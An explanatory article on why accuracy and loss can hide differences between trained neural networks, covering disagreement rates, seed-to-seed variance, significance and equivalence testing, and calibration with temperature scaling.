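# Comparing trained neural networks beyond top-1 accuracy and loss

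## What accuracy and loss average away

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that a training procedure sets using examples. A classifier is a network that assigns inputs to categories, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually compare two classifiers for the same job on accuracy and loss. Both are averages over a set of test examples, so two networks can match on both while treating many individual examples differently. This is harmless for some purposes, but a hospital that replaces its X-ray classifier with one of equal accuracy may find that the new one makes errors on different patients.

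### From an input to a score

A classifier's last layer produces one real number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where z(c) is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes k.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls the logits or probabilities soft predictions and the answer the hard prediction.

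Top-1 accuracy is the share of test examples on which the highest-scoring answer is correct. It doesn't depend on how far that answer leads, so a correct answer counts the same whether it barely outscores the next one or gets nearly all the probability.

Log-likelihood loss (NLL, also called cross-entropy) is the average of −ln p over all examples, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. With the three probabilities above, the example contributes 0.41 if the top class is correct, 1.41 if the middle one is and 2.41 if the bottom one is. The loss is zero only when the network puts all its probability on the correct answer for every example, and it has no upper limit.

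A language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the correct answer is the token that came next. People usually report its loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens was one in ten.

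*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) summarises how developers normally produce such a model. They split the available examples at random, choose a network design, adjust the weights to lower the loss on one part of the data, and use the other part to refine their choices. Further examples from the same source that played no role in any of this can serve as the in-distribution test set. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some moment in training. A loss curve plots the NLL against the amount of training, so each point is again an average, for one checkpoint.

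### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two models with the same accuracy can make different errors. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 test examples correctly, so both have 90% accuracy. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 100 examples, their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give different answers, is 0%, and they are the same classifier on this test set. If they fail on two separate sets of 100 examples, exactly one of them is correct on 200 examples, and their disagreement rate is 20%. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 10 shared failures and a disagreement rate of at least 18%.

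These extremes follow from a general rule. Write a and b for the two error rates and d for the disagreement rate. If each example has a single correct answer, then

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ a + b.

Two different answers cannot both be correct, so at least one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. The disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, a + b. For the lower limit, suppose that A makes more errors than B. B is wrong on only a share b of all examples, so on at least a − b of them A is wrong and B is right, and their answers differ. Klabunde and colleagues give the same limits, with the upper one capped at 100%, and use them to judge whether an observed disagreement rate is high or low for models of a given accuracy.

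Two equally accurate models can disagree on as little as none of the test set or as much as twice their error rate. Two models with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of examples, while two with 60% accuracy can disagree on up to 80%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models make the same predictions on hard tests, where errors are common.

The cancellation also happens in practice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used public records of individual test answers to compare language models with compressed versions of themselves, which store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145 it got a different set of questions right. Across all 145, the median share of flips (questions on which exactly one of the two models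 is correct) was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on such a small test, and that the records reflect what people chose to publish, so they don't show how compression behaves on average.

When a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, some of the flips seen in a single pass through a test may be luck. To address this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, the procedure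 found no changes.

The average score on 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, rose by 1.4 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model did reliably better on 7.6% of the questions and reliably worse on 4.4%. All nine combinations of model upgrade and test showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. A customer whose work resembled the 4.4% would have got worse results after upgrading, and the published average would not have shown this. Detecting such losses requires results for each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish these results alongside their averages.

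### Equal loss, different confidence

The loss often distinguishes models with the same accuracy because it takes probabilities into account, but it is also an average and can hide differences between them. Suppose that, on a task with two classes, model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.64 on every example, while model B gives it 0.8 on half of the examples and 0.512 on the rest. Both models have 100% accuracy and the same mean cross-entropy, about 0.446.

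| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, half of the examples | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the correct class, other half | 0.64 | 0.512 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| NLL | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Answers with at least 75% confidence | none | half |

Both models always favour the correct class, so they have perfect accuracy and never disagree. Their losses match because an average of logarithms depends only on the product of the probabilities, and 0.8 × 0.512 equals 0.64 × 0.64. The difference in the last row would matter in the many systems that act on a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold and send all other cases to a person. With a threshold of 75%, a system using model A would send every case to a person, while one using model B would send half.

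*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in language models. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower probability on one token can cancel a higher one on another. Dutta and colleagues plotted how compression changed the log-probability of each token in a standard text, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around the original values. Such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, however large it is, but when they added artificial noise, the generated text got worse as the noise grew. They offer the noise as an analogy and are unsure how accurately it describes compression. The analogy cannot be exact, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the log-probability of a token that the model already predicts with near certainty can barely rise.

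### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes the differences between tied models to what the training data leave undetermined. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources.

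Their simplest illustration is a forecast of an epidemic and involves no neural network. The SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected and recovered. With S and I for the shares that are susceptible and infected, the infected share changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI − I/D,

where β is the rate at which the disease passes from infected to susceptible people and D is the average time for which an infected person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that one number, and every pair of β and D that produces it fits them about equally well.

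With time in days, the pairs β = 0.4, D = 5 and β = 0.3, D = 10 both give an early growth rate of 0.2 per day, so infections double about every three and a half days. The forecasts diverge once susceptible people begin to run out. Growth stops when βS equals 1/D, which happens when half the population is still susceptible in the shorter illness, but only when that share has fallen to a third in the longer one. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (Faris, 2021) derives the height of the peak from the reproduction number R = βD, the number of people one infected person infects at the start. If almost everyone is susceptible at first, the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. The table adds a third pair with the same early growth.

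| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R = βD | Infected at the peak | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% | 94% |

A health service planning hospital beds would care a great deal which row was true, but it could not work that out from the early data. Holding back some of the early days as a test set would not help, because all three rows predict those days about equally well.

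D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the SIR equations, so a wrong model of the disease can't explain the failure. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, and the initial guess for D determined which pair of values they got. Two fits that matched the observed data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Information from outside the case counts, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious, narrows the choice.

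The starting guess corresponds to the seed of a neural network, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image, language and medical networks that differed only in small choices such as the seed. A network has far more free parameters than the epidemic model's two, so the data can leave more undetermined. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes. It is the fraction of all the models a network design can express that have low loss on both training and held-out data but disagree with one another on almost every input from a changed source. They gauge it indirectly by training several models at once, with a penalty that pushes each to rely on different features of the input. They treat the number of models that can satisfy the constraints as an indication of how much the data left undetermined.

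Underspecification is only one reason a model may fail outside its test set. Another is that the training data sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. A second model trained on the same data would probably have learned the same habit and been equally unfit for use. With underspecification, however, models with equally good scores behave differently, and some of them may be sound.

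### What to compare, and with which kind of measure

Models with tied scores can differ in their confidence, like A and B in the two-class example. This can affect calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. The models can also behave differently on particular inputs, or under distribution shift, when the inputs come from a changed source. Their internal computations can differ too.

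Differences of this last kind can stay hidden as long as the inputs resemble the training data. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) built images from two stacked channels, either of which was enough to determine the label. For many versions of the data, the network they trained used one channel and ignored the other. Accuracy on the ordinary test set, where both channels are present, does not reveal which one the network depends on, so the researchers blanked each channel in turn to find out. Their result concerns how a network's design affects which cue it uses, and does not show that networks trained from different seeds would use different cues.

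Measures for comparing models fall into two families. Quality measures, such as accuracy, NLL and perplexity, compare a model's outputs with the correct answers. Distance measures, such as the disagreement rate and KL divergence, compare one model's outputs or internal activations with another's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another; it is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Dutta and colleagues draw the same line between capability metrics and distance metrics. Most distances need no labels, so one can compute them on any available inputs, but counting flips requires the correct answers.

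In both worked examples above, the two models have equal quality scores, but the distances between them are not zero. In the accuracy example with separate errors, the disagreement rate is 20%. In the loss example, the KL divergence from model A's probabilities to model B's averages about 0.051 nats per example, even though the two models always give the same answer.

However, a distance between two models doesn't show which one is better. In Xu and Wu's study, 12% of the knowledge questions changed reliably between the two versions, but that figure doesn't show that most of the changes were improvements. Someone choosing the better of two models therefore needs a quality measure. Dutta and colleagues argue that compressed models should be evaluated with distances, because a compressed model is meant to be a drop-in replacement for the original, and even an improvement may be an unwelcome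 surprise to users. A small distance also shows only that the models behave similarly on the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models may agree merely because the inputs were easy.

Two models from the same training procedure should also be expected to differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models under different seeds and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at successive checkpoints. After a brief uniform phase, the models rapidly became more alike, then sharply diverged, and then all but the smaller ones slowly began to converge again. Larger models reconverged faster.

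## Setting a baseline with repeated training runs

A difference between two models means little unless we know how much models differ when they are trained with the same data, network design and settings but different random seeds. Suppose a hospital's X-ray classifier and its proposed replacement disagree on 5% of images. If retraining the old classifier with a new seed would also change 5% of its answers, then by this measure the replacement is no more disruptive than a routine retraining. If retraining would change only 1%, the choice of seed alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

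Scores vary for three reasons. A test set is a finite sample, and the same model would score slightly differently on another sample from the same source. Training with a new seed produces a different model. Hardware and software can also produce a different model from the same seed, because many fast numerical routines add numbers in a varying order, and rounding makes the result depend on that order.

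### Noise from a finite test set

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the value that an unlimited test set would give. For a model with accuracy p on n independently drawn examples, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 94.4% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points, so about 95% of such scores fall within 0.45 points of the true accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.73 points.

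Two models evaluated on the same test set share much of this noise. Only flips, the examples that exactly one of the models gets right, contribute to the accuracy gap between them. If d is the fraction of examples that are flips and Δ is the accuracy gap, the standard error of the gap is √((d − Δ²)/n). For nearly equal models on 10,000 examples, that is 0.22 points if 5% of the examples are flips and 0.10 points if 1% are. If each model were evaluated on a separate test set of the same size, the standard error would be 0.33 points.

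McNemar's test applies this idea. Let b be the number of examples that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to favour either one. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the common approximate form,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few flips, one can calculate the probability exactly, as for a series of fair coin tosses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in nine fair tosses is 20/512, or about 0.04. The 11 tasks on which the methods agree play no part.

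McNemar's test detects only a net gain or loss in accuracy, so it would find nothing in Singh's exact ties.

### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

A test on too few examples can miss a large difference. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two commercial models on questions in German. In one condition, McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.39), but the confidence interval for the accuracy gap spanned ±25 points, so the data could not rule out a gap large enough to matter to almost any user.

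To show that two models are equivalent, the evaluator has to start from the hypothesis that they differ by a meaningful amount and reject it. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin δ, the largest gap that would be harmless in practice. The null hypothesis of one test is that the true gap is δ or more, and that of the other is that it is −δ or less. The evaluator declares equivalence only if both are rejected. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing that interval with the margin, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on δ.

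Two models can be equivalent despite a statistically significant difference in accuracy, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they are equivalent. Both comparisons below use 10,000 examples, and the first model is 0.3 points more accurate in each.

| Flips | Split | McNemar's χ² | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Equivalent within ±0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
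| 500 | 265 to 235 | 1.7 | no | −0.07 to 0.67 | not shown |
| 100 | 65 to 35 | 8.4 | yes | 0.14 to 0.46 | yes |

The models in the second row differ detectably, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) came close to this result when it compared ratings of two models on a five-point scale with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, entirely above zero and inside the margin.

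The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that route tokens among their sub-networks in different ways. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, five of ten pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. The study also compared two seeds of a single configuration on the same test data. Their losses differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021, which is a statistically significant difference. Such a test compares only two particular models, so determining whether one training recipe is better than another requires several runs of each.

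### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the effect of the seed by training a small ResNet, a standard design for image classification, 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Training length is counted in epochs, or passes through the training data, so the networks with zero epochs are untrained.

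| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

At 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds passed 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average. To find out whether those networks were better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and compared each network's scores on them. The network that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. Someone who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest score would therefore mostly be selecting for luck on that test set. After short training, however, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

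A simple model explains the spread after long training. Let ε(i) be the share of runs that get example i wrong. If a run's error on one example says nothing about its errors on others, test accuracy behaves like the average of n coin tosses, each with its own bias, and its variance across runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε(i)(1 − ε(i)).

Jordan illustrates the independence assumption with two test images, which 36.2% and 60.7% of the networks classified correctly. Under independence, 21.97% of the networks should classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. For the full 64-epoch training, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. For four-epoch training, it predicts 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, so those runs differed in ways that affected many examples at once.

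The spread of 0.15 points between runs is smaller than the standard error of 0.23 because the standard error accounts for drawing new test images, whereas Jordan kept the images and changed the network. Nearly every run classifies the easy images correctly, so those images add almost nothing to the spread.

Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the networks' true accuracy varies, apart from a negligible correction factor. The estimated standard deviation is about 0.03 points at 64 epochs and 0.52 points at four.

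The formula also connects seed noise to McNemar's test. Two independent runs produce a flip on example i with probability 2ε(i)(1 − ε(i)). At 64 epochs, this implies flips on about 4.2% of the test images and a paired standard error of 0.205 points. The formula predicts the same spread, √2 × 0.145 points, for the gap between two runs. When errors are independent, McNemar's test therefore already accounts for seed noise, and it should give a significant result for two runs of the same recipe only about 5% of the time.

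For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a shortcut that needs only one run. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: of the examples that 30% of runs label positive, 30% really are positive. (The same property implies that two runs disagree about as often as each of them errs.) Take an example that a share q of runs label positive. Its true label is positive with probability q, so the expected error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error across runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over a test set of n examples, and ignoring the small variation in true accuracy, the variance of the score is

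error rate / 2n.

A classifier with a 5% error rate on 10,000 examples should therefore vary by about 0.16 points from seed to seed. Jordan (2024), the conference version of the same paper, reports a test on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, in which the formula explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks in seed-to-seed spread. With k classes, the same reasoning shows only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk.

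### When the seed changes the quality of the model

Jordan found two exceptions. The first was the fine-tuning of BERT-Large, a language model already trained on general text that is then trained further for one task. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large and the smaller BERT-Base 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. The estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 for BERT-Large, so almost all of BERT-Large's variation came from real differences between the trained models. When runs differ this much, it makes sense to train several times and keep the run that does best on validation data.

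*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with a more recent fine-tuning recipe. On a 1,000-question benchmark, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty implied by the finite test set. The project had previously compared recipes assuming that a rerun would give the same score.

The other exception was data from a different source than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation images, 0.257 on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, and about 0.18 on two other shifted sets. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the random seed affected results more on shifted data. A seed baseline measured on the ordinary test set will therefore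 understate the differences that users may see on other data.

Training setups with the same average accuracy can differ in how much their accuracy varies between runs. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 recipe by removing either 80% of the training data or data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images. Both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was over 3.5 times larger without augmentation than with less data.

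### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time and held the others constant to test whether each contributes its own part of the variation. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs per condition and an average accuracy of about 90%. One source was cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations that runs faster when allowed to produce slightly different results each time. In their most extreme condition, they changed a single starting weight by one bit, the smallest change the number format allows.

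| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| cuDNN only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing the single bit produced nearly as much variation as changing everything together. Two runs that differed only in that bit were 0.18 points apart in accuracy after one epoch and 10.42 points after three. The gap shrank to about 0.1 points by the end of training, but the pairwise disagreement in the table shows that runs with similar final scores still gave different answers on many examples.

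Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training, which amplifies any difference in the weights, however small, until the runs differ about as much as unrelated runs. In networks with a single layer of weights, a one-bit change left all test predictions the same. Adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the effect. It was weaker on MNIST, an easy handwritten-digit recognition task, where the one-bit change produced a disagreement of 0.30% and all sources together produced 0.56%.

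Jordan replicated the result and found that it depends on the length of training. After 128 epochs, runs that differed only in one starting weight, multiplied by 1.001, disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. After short training, disagreement was 7.0–7.5% with the small change and about 8.5% with different seeds.

### Language-model pretraining

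Repeated runs are rare for language models because pretraining (the initial training on general text) is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers often differed. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on about 62%.

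Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with lower accuracy and spikes in their loss. None of the runs at smaller sizes were outliers of this kind, so a team that estimated seed variance only on small models would have missed the problem.

In larger runs, benchmark scores can differ between repeats by as much as many published improvements. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that a new initialisation or data order can shift accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. An apparent gain of 2% at that scale may therefore be due to chance.

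The loss varies much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights five times per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the pattern fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that the effects of different sources of randomness are not additive. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions for frequent tokens and function words converged across seeds faster and more reliably than those for rare tokens and content words. An average over all tokens can hide this difference.

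Repeated runs can show that one measured effect is consistent and another is not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from starting their training on artificial sequences. Across three seeds of a 3-billion-weight model, the average benchmark gain ranged from 1.7 to 1.9 points, while the baseline's score varied by 0.5. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone with only one run could have concluded that the method either hurt or helped.

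### How many runs, and which seeds

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. If scores have standard deviation s across seeds, detecting a true difference of Δ between two recipes with 80% probability takes roughly 16(s/Δ)² runs of each. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points on CIFAR-10, detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes four runs of each recipe, and detecting 0.1 points takes 36. With BERT-Large's standard deviation of 2.24 points, detecting even a 1-point difference takes about 80. These figures are slightly too low when the number of runs is small, because s is then uncertain too.

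A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Three runs can therefore reveal that a recipe is unstable, but three similar scores aren't enough to establish that it is stable. Five to ten runs are a reasonable baseline when training takes little compute. Ten runs also provide 45 pairs for measuring disagreement or any other distance, although the pairs are not independent because each run appears in nine of them.

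For a baseline, it is best to vary every seed at once. After long training, varying one source of randomness usually produces about as much variation as varying all of them, but after short training it may produce less. In Jordan's four-epoch runs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when all sources varied. Forcing the software to be deterministic helps reproduce a particular run, but it doesn't make the recipe less sensitive to the seed, and Summers and Dinneen report that it reduces training speed by about 15%.

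When only one training run is available, the variation in scores between its last checkpoints can give a rough idea of the noise between runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models with a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also varied more between the last checkpoints of a run (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Five checkpoints gave a crude estimate of checkpoint noise on almost all benchmarks, and 20 gave an estimate within 20% on 34 of 39. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also made small models better at predicting which of two large models would score higher, raising the share of correct predictions on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

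Such a correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but checkpoint noise and seed noise may still differ in size. The last checkpoints of one run also share the same early training, so they can look steady even if the whole run is an outlier. The loss curve is therefore worth checking, as both outliers in PolyPythias had loss spikes. With one run of each recipe, McNemar's test or an equivalence test can still compare the two finished models. This is enough for someone choosing between them, but the result may not hold if either is retrained.

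## What the loss contains and what matching loss curves leave open

Developers often compare training runs by their loss curves because a language model's loss varies less between seeds than its benchmark scores do. But the loss depends both on how well a model's predictions separate examples with different answers and on whether its confidence is at the right level. A simple adjustment after training can often correct the confidence, so two models with equal losses may have different losses afterwards. They may also perform differently on tasks that the loss doesn't measure.

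### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted probability once the correct answer is available. It is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot lower the expected penalty by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if every other report makes the penalty worse. NLL is strictly proper. So is the Brier score,

Σ (p(k) − y(k))²,

where p(k) is the predicted probability of class k, and y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Brier score of a single prediction is at most 2, whereas NLL has no upper limit.

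A short calculation shows that NLL is proper for two classes. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is zero only at p = q, where the loss is lowest.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability given to the correct class. A forecaster who knows that rain has a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

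### Calibration error and refinement error

Take all the test examples that receive the same predicted probabilities p from a model, and let c(k) be the share of them for which class k is correct. Their average NLL is

−Σ c(k) ln p(k) = Σ c(k) ln(c(k)/p(k)) − Σ c(k) ln c(k).

The first sum on the right is the KL divergence between the actual frequencies and the predicted probabilities. Averaged over all such groups, it is the model's calibration error. The remaining term is the entropy of the correct answers within the group, which is high when the model gives the same prediction to examples with different answers. Its average over the groups is the refinement error, so

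expected NLL = calibration error + refinement error.

The Brier score splits the same way. Its calibration error is the squared distance between p and c, and its refinement error is Σ c(k)(1 − c(k)).

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecast of 30% every day has no calibration error, but it doesn't separate wet days from dry ones, so its refinement error is 0.611. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry day has a calibration error of 0.105 but no refinement error, because anyone who noticed the pattern could read "90%" as certain rain and "10%" as certain dry weather.

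Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this kind of relabelling exactly defines the split between refinement error and calibration error. The refinement error is the lowest loss that a function can reach by replacing each prediction with another, and the calibration error is how much the best such function reduces the loss. No relabelling can remove the refinement error, because two patients with identical predictions will still have identical predictions afterwards.

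Part of the refinement error comes from randomness in the data that no model could predict, and it is the same for every model on the same data. So if two models differ in refinement error, one must be better at distinguishing examples with different true probabilities.

On a real test set, almost every example has its own p, so an unrestricted relabelling could assign each example its correct answer and bring the loss to zero. This makes the exact split useless, so evaluators allow only a small family of relabellings, usually temperature scaling.

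### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way of calibrating neural networks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the finished network on labelled validation examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set, and store the logits.
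2. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on these examples.
3. Divide the test logits by this T, and compute the probabilities and the test NLL from the result.

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling never changes top-1 accuracy.

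Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it has little risk of overfitting the validation set. Guo and colleagues also tried a method that learns a full matrix of adjustments. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the test NLL from 1.50 to 1.04, but the matrix method raised it to 2.56.

The search for T is quick because the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so it has no false minima. Berta and colleagues find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval. If the model gets every validation example right, the best T approaches zero and all confidences approach 100%. To prevent this, they mix a small, equal probability for every class into the predictions.

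Temperature scaling fits a single temperature T, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. The NLL after scaling still includes the remaining calibration error, so it tends to overestimate the refinement error.

### When recalibration reverses a comparison

Consider two models for a task with two classes. Model A gives all its answers a confidence of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time. Model B gives all its answers a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time.

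| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| NLL | 0.470 | 0.423 |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0 |
| Refinement error | 0.325 | 0.423 |
| NLL after temperature scaling | 0.325 | 0.423 |
| Brier score before temperature scaling | 0.196 | 0.255 |

Model B has the lower NLL before temperature scaling, but model A does afterward. In a two-class task, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit difference of ln 99, or 4.60, and a confidence of 0.90 to ln 9, or 2.20. Dividing A's logits by a temperature T of 2.09 therefore turns 0.99 into 0.90 and removes all of A's calibration error. B is already calibrated, so its best T is 1.

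A's high NLL comes almost entirely from its errors. Each error has a loss of 4.61, and together they contribute 0.461 of the 0.470. The Brier score penalises confident errors less severely, and A does better on it even before recalibration. Two strictly proper scores can therefore rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, because propriety guarantees only that both scores are lowest for a perfect forecast.

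The same reversal occurs with real networks. Guo and colleagues published the NLL of five networks on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, before and after temperature scaling. In three of the 20 pairs of networks on the same dataset, scaling reverses which network has the lower NLL.

| Dataset | Network | Error rate | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet 40 | 5.91% | 0.223 | 0.175 |
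| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110, stochastic depth | 5.64% | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet 40 | 26.45% | 1.013 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110, stochastic depth | 24.91% | 1.116 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 32 | 28.00% | 1.343 | 1.057 |
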